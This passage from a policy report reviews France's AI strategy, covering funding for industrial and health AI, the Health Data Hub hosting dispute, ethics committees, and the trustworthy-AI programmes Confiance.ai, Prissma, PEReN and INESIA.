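Far more money went to industrial research. In 2021 the ministry reported ten large research and development projects, including Neurolead, which used AI to screen possible drugs, and EXPRESSo, in which the car parts maker Valeo worked on using AI to produce power modules. The Court counts more than 600 Bpifrance-backed industrial projects since 2020 that include AI, many of them in health and the car industry. The two figures are not comparable, because the ministry seems to have counted projects centred on AI, whereas the Court counted any project with an AI component, over several more years.

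Eight large industrial groups, including Thales, Renault and Air Liquide, also signed a manifesto on AI when the ministry presented the economic strand of the strategy, and the number of signatories later rose to 16. They support about ten research and teaching chairs and finance more than a hundred doctoral theses. This support helped laboratories, but the signatories already took AI seriously, and the DGE had the harder task of reaching other companies.

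In health, the main scheme was the Grand Défi on improving medical diagnosis with AI. The government's innovation council chose the subject in July 2018, and the state's fund for innovation and industry paid for the programme. The DGE's report for that year gives a budget of €30 million. Olivier Clatz, recruited by the state to direct it, wanted to get diagnostic tools into use faster, make algorithms easier to test and organise medical data better. He warned in 2019 that health care changes slowly and that AI would take time to have an effect.

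The programme financed 17 projects. The Court calls the results mixed, particularly for projects involving the competitiveness clusters, which are regional networks of companies and laboratories. Several projects were still open in June 2025. The largest, led by the federation of medical specialities, had carried out very little of its planned work.

Clatz's warning might excuse some of the delay, but the Court also found poor management. The Grands Défis lost momentum when the people in charge of them left, and the state then kept incomplete records of the money and the results, so it is hard to tell whether projects failed because of their own flaws or because they lost support.

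### Health data, defence and the environment

Developers of medical AI also needed patient data. The state created the Health Data Hub in July 2019 to bring together the health data of everyone treated in France and give researchers and companies secure access to them. The Hub was part of the public services strand and received about €80 million. The DGE became involved in the dispute over where to store the data, although it did not run the Hub.

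The Hub opened early, in April 2020, because of the pandemic, and stored its data on a large American company's cloud. Critics objected that this endangered privacy and French sovereignty. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, noted that the data could not legally leave the European Union. But it found that requests for the data from American intelligence services could not be entirely ruled out, and it required special precautions. The government promised to move the Hub to a European provider within two years, but missed the deadline.

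The DGE studied what French cloud providers could offer, and it wanted a French "trusted cloud" industry to develop. It was already leading two working groups with companies on the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American providers wherever the data are stored. By 2021, applicants to sponsor a Challenge IA were also assessed on how they would deal with such laws if they used the cloud.

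The study did not settle the matter, and in January 2022 the state stopped seeking the data protection authority's permission to put a copy of the main national health database in the Hub, because it expected a refusal. Each project still needed its own approval and then had to wait for the national health insurance fund to supply the data, and the two steps together could take more than six months. The government announced a tender for sovereign hosting only in July 2025, with the service due to start in summer 2026.

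The Court criticised the debate for concentrating on where the data were stored. In its view, officials did not weigh the benefits for patients and the economy against the actual risks, or compare the Hub's data with other sensitive data on foreign clouds. The criticism is fair with regard to the delay, which also harmed patients and researchers. But a leak of health data cannot be undone, and the government had made its own position worse by choosing a provider before looking for alternatives.

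Defence had much more money, nearly all of it outside the DGE's control. The armed forces ministry spent an average of €100 million a year on AI projects. Its main project, ARTEMIS.IA, provided a first working platform for military intelligence from 2023. The DGE's contribution was small by comparison. Through Challenges IA, it helped Thales look for ways to recognise rare objects in aerial photographs, and helped the missile maker MBDA develop a simulator of defence strategies.

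The environment received the least attention of the four sectors. It had no Grand Défi, and none of the four data projects was mainly about it. The first round of Challenges IA included one environmental project, a platform with which the Alpes-Maritimes department hoped to predict floods, forest fires, heatwaves and pollution.

### More money for AI, but little sign of wider use

The government's strongest figures are on funding. The ministry's 2021 press kit shows that the aid Bpifrance managed for AI projects increased almost sevenfold. Amounts in the table are in millions of euros, and the last column is the difference between the other two.

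| Year | Total AI aid | From the PIA | From other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 170 | 69 | 101 |
| 2020 | 600 | 183 | 417 |
| 2021 | 1,180 | 526 | 654 |

These sums show that many more publicly funded projects involved AI, or at least that more were labelled as AI. Most of the money came from outside the strategy. The total includes regional aid and general innovation competitions, and the PIA's share for 2021 alone is nearly twice what the ministry counted as public spending on the economic strand for the whole first phase. The ministry gives no figures for innovation aid as a whole, so AI's share of it may have grown more slowly than the amounts in the table. The press kit is dated 8 November, so the 2021 figure cannot cover a full year's payments.

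The ministry also cited figures from the association France Digitale, which counted 502 AI start-ups in 2021, 11% more than a year earlier. They employed 13,459 people, up 35%, and had raised €1.6 billion that year, compared with €708 million in 2020. These figures are good evidence that the sector was growing and that convincing investors, the first obstacle on the 2019 list, had become easier. They do not show that the DGE's schemes caused this. Investors may have been responding to the progress of AI worldwide, and a dozen challenges could have reached only a small part of the sector.

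The number of AI start-ups also varies by source. Bpifrance had found 550 in 2019, so comparing its count with France Digitale's would show an apparent loss of 48 in two years. France Digitale's own series is the safer guide to the trend.

The foreign laboratories are the weakest evidence that the economic strand worked. Of the 11 companies on the ministry's 2021 list, five (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Fujitsu and IBM) already appeared in the July 2019 press kit as having research centres in France. The ministry was only then presenting the economic strand, so the strand cannot have attracted them. Macron's speech of March 2018 may have helped, and some companies may have expanded later. But the ministry also said that the research tax credit and special visas had helped, and France's supply of mathematicians and engineers was much older than the strategy.

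All these figures describe companies that make or study AI. The Court looked at whether other companies had started to use it, and found progress less clear there than in research. Support for the sectors most exposed to AI had been very limited or nonexistent, and the auditors warned that France might fall behind as a result. Even in the second phase, the state budgeted only €10 million, or 1% of the total, for adoption by companies.

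The Court's finding fits what is known about the schemes, but it is a judgement about what the state did. The auditors did not measure how many companies adopted AI between 2018 and 2022, or how many would have done so without help. The economic strand has not been fully evaluated, so the DGE's study of Challenges IA remains the most direct evidence of whether any of these schemes persuaded companies to use AI.

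## Ethics and trustworthy AI

Challenges IA had lacked rigorous testing. The state funded work on test methods under a separate theme of the strategy, ethics. Villani's main ethical concern had been that algorithms might treat people unfairly, but most of the identifiable money went to helping manufacturers show that AI was reliable enough for aircraft, cars and factories.

### Villani's proposals

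In his chapter on ethics, Villani (2018) focused on everyday algorithms, such as those that choose what news people see or help decide who gets a job or a loan. He argued that society could not accept important decisions that nobody could explain. Machine learning had made decisions harder to explain, because a deep neural network can learn millions of parameters from data and it is almost impossible to trace how these produce a particular result.

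He wanted a body of sworn experts to audit algorithms and databases. Courts, independent authorities and the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, could call on them, and their findings would count as evidence. The experts could sometimes test a program without reading its source code. For example, they could check a recruitment site for sex discrimination by submitting many CVs from men and women with the same careers and comparing the interview offers. The state could oblige the company to open an interface for such tests. The auditors would also have to check that the company was not showing them a special version of the program, much as carmakers had cheated in emissions tests.

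Villani thought associations and journalists should be able to run audits too, with technical support and help getting data. He proposed a "discrimination impact assessment" to make designers consider the social effects of an algorithm, modelled on the privacy assessments that EU law required for some uses of personal data. He also asked for public research on explainable AI, ethics teaching throughout the training of engineers and computer scientists, and a permanent ethics committee.

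The state eventually created the committee, and it funded research on explainable AI, though largely for industrial systems. But the Cour des comptes found that raising awareness of the new ethical questions was not a priority in the first phase, and the higher education strand, which could have paid for ethics courses, never went ahead. The Court's account does not mention sworn auditors, support for citizens' audits or a discrimination impact assessment, so these probably remained proposals.

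### The ethics committees

France has had a national ethics committee for the life sciences and health, the CCNE, since 1983. In July 2019 the Prime Minister asked its president to launch a pilot committee for digital technology. According to *The French National Committee for Digital Ethics*, this request was part of the AI strategy and in line with Villani's recommendations. The pilot committee, the CNPEN, began in December 2019 with 27 members, according to its *Synthèse des contributions* (2022).

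The members included digital specialists from universities and companies, philosophers, doctors and lawyers. They could choose their own subjects or answer questions referred to them. A working group drafted each opinion and the full committee met monthly to debate the drafts, according to CNPEN (2022). The committee also had to work out how France should organise debate on digital ethics, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un comité d'éthique spécifique au numérique planchera sur l'IA en santé* reported.

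The pilot lasted more than four years. A decree of May 2024 created a permanent successor, and CCNEN (2025) announced its members, with Claude Kirchner as president, in September 2025. Villani's proposal for a standing committee therefore took seven and a half years to carry out. The committee is purely advisory. CCNE (2024) lists the President, ministers, universities and recognised foundations as able to refer questions to it, but does not list individual citizens. Villani had wanted citizens to be able to refer questions and to sit on the committee.

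The armed forces have had their own ethics committee since January 2020. The Court lists the committee's opinions on autonomy in lethal weapons (April 2021), the digital environment of soldiers (April 2022) and military uses of AI (January 2025). Villani had also suggested a separate observatory to monitor the spread of autonomous weapons.

### The Grand Défi on trustworthy AI

In 2021 the Ministère de l'Économie defined trustworthy AI as technologies for evaluating, auditing and certifying algorithms, so that they were no longer black boxes. Villani had also used the image of a black box, but the main programme in this field had a different purpose from his audits. This programme, a Grand Défi, aimed to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable. The innovation council chose it in July 2018, along with the Grand Défi on medical diagnosis.

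Julien Chiaroni directed the programme from the general secretariat for investment. The Grands Défis belonged to the DGE's economic strand, but neither Chiaroni nor the Court mentions the DGE having a role in running this one.

Chiaroni (2021), in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle*, explained the priorities by noting that a bad decision by an autonomous car can kill, whereas a bad film recommendation only spoils an evening. He accepted that search engines and recommendation systems needed ethical guarantees, but thought most of them posed little or no risk to people or property. The programme was for "critical" systems such as autonomous vehicles, aids for pilots, medical diagnosis and industrial control. Chiaroni still counted bias among the problems to solve, but many of the algorithms that had worried Villani most were outside the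 main programme.

Chiaroni argued that testing an algorithm alone was not enough, because its behaviour also depends on the data, the electronics and the setting in which people use it. Engineers should define that setting and collect evidence of reliability at every stage of design, which would leave fewer tests for the end. Those tests could rely partly on simulation, but a regulator could accept simulated results only if someone had first shown that the simulator was accurate.

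He therefore saw a need for safer design, better evaluation and common standards. The programme had three parts that roughly matched these needs: Confiance.ai, Prissma and the standards work led by Afnor.

### Confiance.ai

SystemX, one of the technological research institutes, led Confiance.ai from January 2021 to September 2024. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists 13 founding members: nine companies, including Airbus, Renault and Thales, and four research bodies, including Inria.

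Companies provided €15 million of the €45 million budget. The remaining €30 million equals about a quarter of the state commitments the Court counts for the whole economic strand. Sources differ on where the public money came from. The Court names the fund for innovation and industry, ActuIA names the PIA, and SystemX names France 2030. These labels may overlap, but they make the funding harder to trace.

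One of the programme's methods was the "assurance case", a structured argument that a system has a required property. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.ai project deploying AI in the service of critical systems* explains that several industries already used it. The engineer starts with the property, the conditions in which the system will operate, and evidence such as test results, then divides the property into smaller claims that are easier to demonstrate.

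To show that a camera system that helps an aircraft land finds the runway reliably, an engineer might make separate claims about the weather and airports in the training images, the error rate on new images, and what the system does when the view is unclear. The engineer then checks whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together establish that the system is reliable. A certifier can follow the resulting document step by step and easily see which claims lack enough evidence. But if the engineer forgets a condition, such as snow on the runway, the argument can look complete and still be wrong.

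The programme's real test cases included autonomous landing, object detection for self-driving cars, predictive maintenance and the inspection of manufactured parts. The European Trustworthy AI Association, which now looks after the results, counts more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools, and says the programme validated them on over a dozen industrial cases. The Court counts more than 100 software components online, at varying levels of maturity. The programme published a white paper on trustworthy AI in critical systems in October 2022 and released its full method in March 2024.

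This was a more serious attempt to solve the testing problem than Challenges IA, because large companies put in money and worked on their own problems. But a count of tools does not show how many of them engineers now use in products on the market.

### Prissma and the standards work

Prissma was a research platform for the safety and security of autonomous mobility. Self-driving vehicles suited Chiaroni's ideas about evaluation because no affordable number of road tests could cover every situation a car might face. The Court lists Prissma as one of the programme's three parts but reports no results from it.

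Afnor, the French standards association, coordinated a strategy to bring many more companies into the European and international bodies that write AI standards. These standards are voluntary, but they can determine what a company must show before calling a system safe, so companies that help write them have an advantage. When Chiaroni wrote in 2021, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was already working on terminology and risk management for AI, and Germany had published a national roadmap.

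The Court does not say how many companies joined, which would be the obvious measure of success. Some outside evidence suggests that the work mattered. In 2023 the think tank Institut Montaigne described France as a driving force in European standardisation. Afnor later wrote a reference framework for AI that uses less energy, which by 2025 was on its way to becoming an international standard.

### PEReN and RegalIA

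The DGE was more closely involved in overseeing algorithms than in the Grand Défi. A decree of 31 August 2020 created the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN), a team of data scientists that studies how digital platforms work. The ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs share authority over it, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, the competition authority. ActuIA reported that the head of the DGE is responsible for PEReN's administration and finances.

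According to the Ministère de la Culture, state services and independent authorities can call on PEReN when they need to examine a platform or prepare new rules. PEReN is therefore the nearest equivalent to Villani's corps of auditors, although it concentrates on platforms and works for public authorities. Villani also wanted experts whose findings would serve as evidence in lawsuits. Some of PEReN's work is confidential, and its *Rapport d'activité 2021* omits some projects, so outsiders cannot fully judge its record. PEReN's technical means are still developing. The French government (2025) issued a decree in August 2025 on how it may automatically collect data from digital services for its experiments.

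Inria ran a pilot project, RegalIA, that brought in public researchers to support PEReN. The funding came from the public services strand, the digital directorate's part of the strategy, although PEReN was under the DGE. The Court describes the project's purpose but not its results.

### The Global Partnership on AI and the OECD principles

The public services strand also covered the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France started during their G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019. The partnership organises expert work to guide governments on trustworthy AI, AI's effects on jobs, data governance, and innovation. Inria hosts the French centre of expertise, and the other two are in Canada and Japan.

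France also worked hard on the OECD's 2019 principles on AI, which the Court calls the first intergovernmental standard for innovative and trustworthy AI. Neither the principles nor the partnership can bind companies, but they gave France a place in later negotiations. The Court considers the partnership's collaboration with the OECD, which France initiated in 2023, one of the main forums for international AI governance.

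### A lead in one kind of safety

Institut Montaigne's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023) called France a leader in Europe on safe and trustworthy AI and listed the Grand Défi among its strengths. But the think tank wanted much more work on general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. It proposed spending €100 million on a project to develop safe ones, more than three times the public contribution to Confiance.ai. It also proposed a research centre on how to specify human preferences for AI, a field it considered almost unexplored. Five years after Villani had asked for ethics teaching, it wanted the state to fund AI courses only if they included a module on safety and trust.

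Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) judged that France had fallen behind, because Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced AI safety institutes and France had not.

These two judgements are compatible. France had invested in proving the reliability of systems with a defined job and known operating conditions. A general-purpose chatbot has neither, so engineers cannot easily list everything it must do correctly. The 2018 choice made sense for a country with large aerospace, car and defence companies, but it left the state with less to build on when general-purpose models became the main concern.

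The Court's criticism that the Grands Défis lost momentum when their leaders left applies only partly to trustworthy AI. Confiance.ai continued until 2024, and its members then set up an association to maintain the results. It probably helped that SystemX and the industrial partners had their own reasons to continue and did not depend on one official. The missing results for Prissma fit the criticism better.

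### What survives

After Confiance.ai ended, its members decided to maintain the tools, continue the research and promote industrial use across Europe, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*. IRT SystemX was still taking part in ISO, European and Afnor standards committees in July 2025 (IRT SystemX, 2025). Its follow-up project, CSIA, covers both generative and hybrid AI. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* lists six industrial partners, four of which were founding members of Confiance.ai. Airbus, Renault, Valeo, Air Liquide and Atos are not on the list, though the project is open to new partners.

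Part of the link with the DGE's later work is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the DGE and the general secretariat for defence and national security have jointly steered since 2025. INESIA has no legal structure of its own and is a network of PEReN, Inria, the cybersecurity agency Anssi and the national testing laboratory LNE. Two of these four members worked on RegalIA or benefited from it.

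The connection with the EU AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the Union, is less clear. The DGE steers French participation in European facilities where developers can test their models and check that they comply with regulations. France also coordinates TestAI, which prepares for testing under the Act. The Court does not trace either activity back to Confiance.ai. It does show that INESIA's funding was slow to arrive. By 30 June 2025, the state had committed none of the €36 million it had planned for evaluation and security and had not yet chosen an operator.
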